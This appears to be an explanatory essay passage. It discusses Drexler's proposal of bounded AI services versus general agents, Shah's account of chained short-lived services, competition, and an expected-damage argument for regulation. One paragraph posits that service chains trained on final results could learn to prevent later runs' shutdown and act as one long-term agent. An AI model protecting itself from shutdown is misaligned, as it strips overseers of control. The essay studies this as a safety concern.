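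Drexler gives a translator as an example of a superintelligent system that isn't an agent. To translate a chemistry book well, it may need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human motives. But it only takes in text in one language and returns text in another. It could have superhuman knowledge without planning to change anything in the world.

Some services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents. For decisions with large effects, Drexler suggests that systems should let people choose among several options. Another service could predict how people would react to each option. AI could also speed up AI research without any single system trying to improve itself, since researchers would use each advance to build the next set of tools. Drexler worries more about what people would do with these services than about the services taking over.

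Shah describes how AI services that each run for a short time might carry out a long project. One system spends an hour making a plan. Another spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever runs after it. A thousand-hour project would then take about a thousand runs, and none would need a goal that extends beyond its own hour.

Whether this works depends on how developers score the runs. If they score each run only on its own hour, preventing a shutdown in the next hour doesn't raise its score. If they train the whole chain on the final result, early runs can learn to protect later ones, and the chain may behave like a single agent with a long-term goal. Shah acknowledges that we could describe a collection of services as maximising its total reward over all time. He hopes for systems whose limits are part of how they reason, but doesn't claim to know how to build them.

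People may also prefer general agents because they are more useful. When someone raised this with Drexler, he replied that general learning is different from being good at everything. He asked what single reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling a tennis-playing robot, and argued that these are separate tasks.

Language models have since weakened part of that answer. A model can learn a good deal of chemistry and Greek from the single task of predicting text, and developers can then train it to act as an agent in many areas. But such a model still usually works on one assignment at a time, so being able to work in many areas doesn't by itself give it one goal that covers everything it does.

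A commenter on Shah's essay argued that competition would push the alternatives towards goal-directed agents, because the alternatives would have to be both safe and efficient, while goal-directed agents are efficient without extra work. Shah replied that a real chance of catastrophe is itself an economic cost, and hoped the evidence would persuade developers to avoid it. He accepted that they might underestimate the risk or feel forced to race.

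Even a developer who estimates the risk correctly may not bear most of the cost. Suppose a general agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a set of bounded services, but have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, ten times the gain. But a company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. It would expect to profit from using the agent unless a regulator stopped it or made it insure against the full damage.
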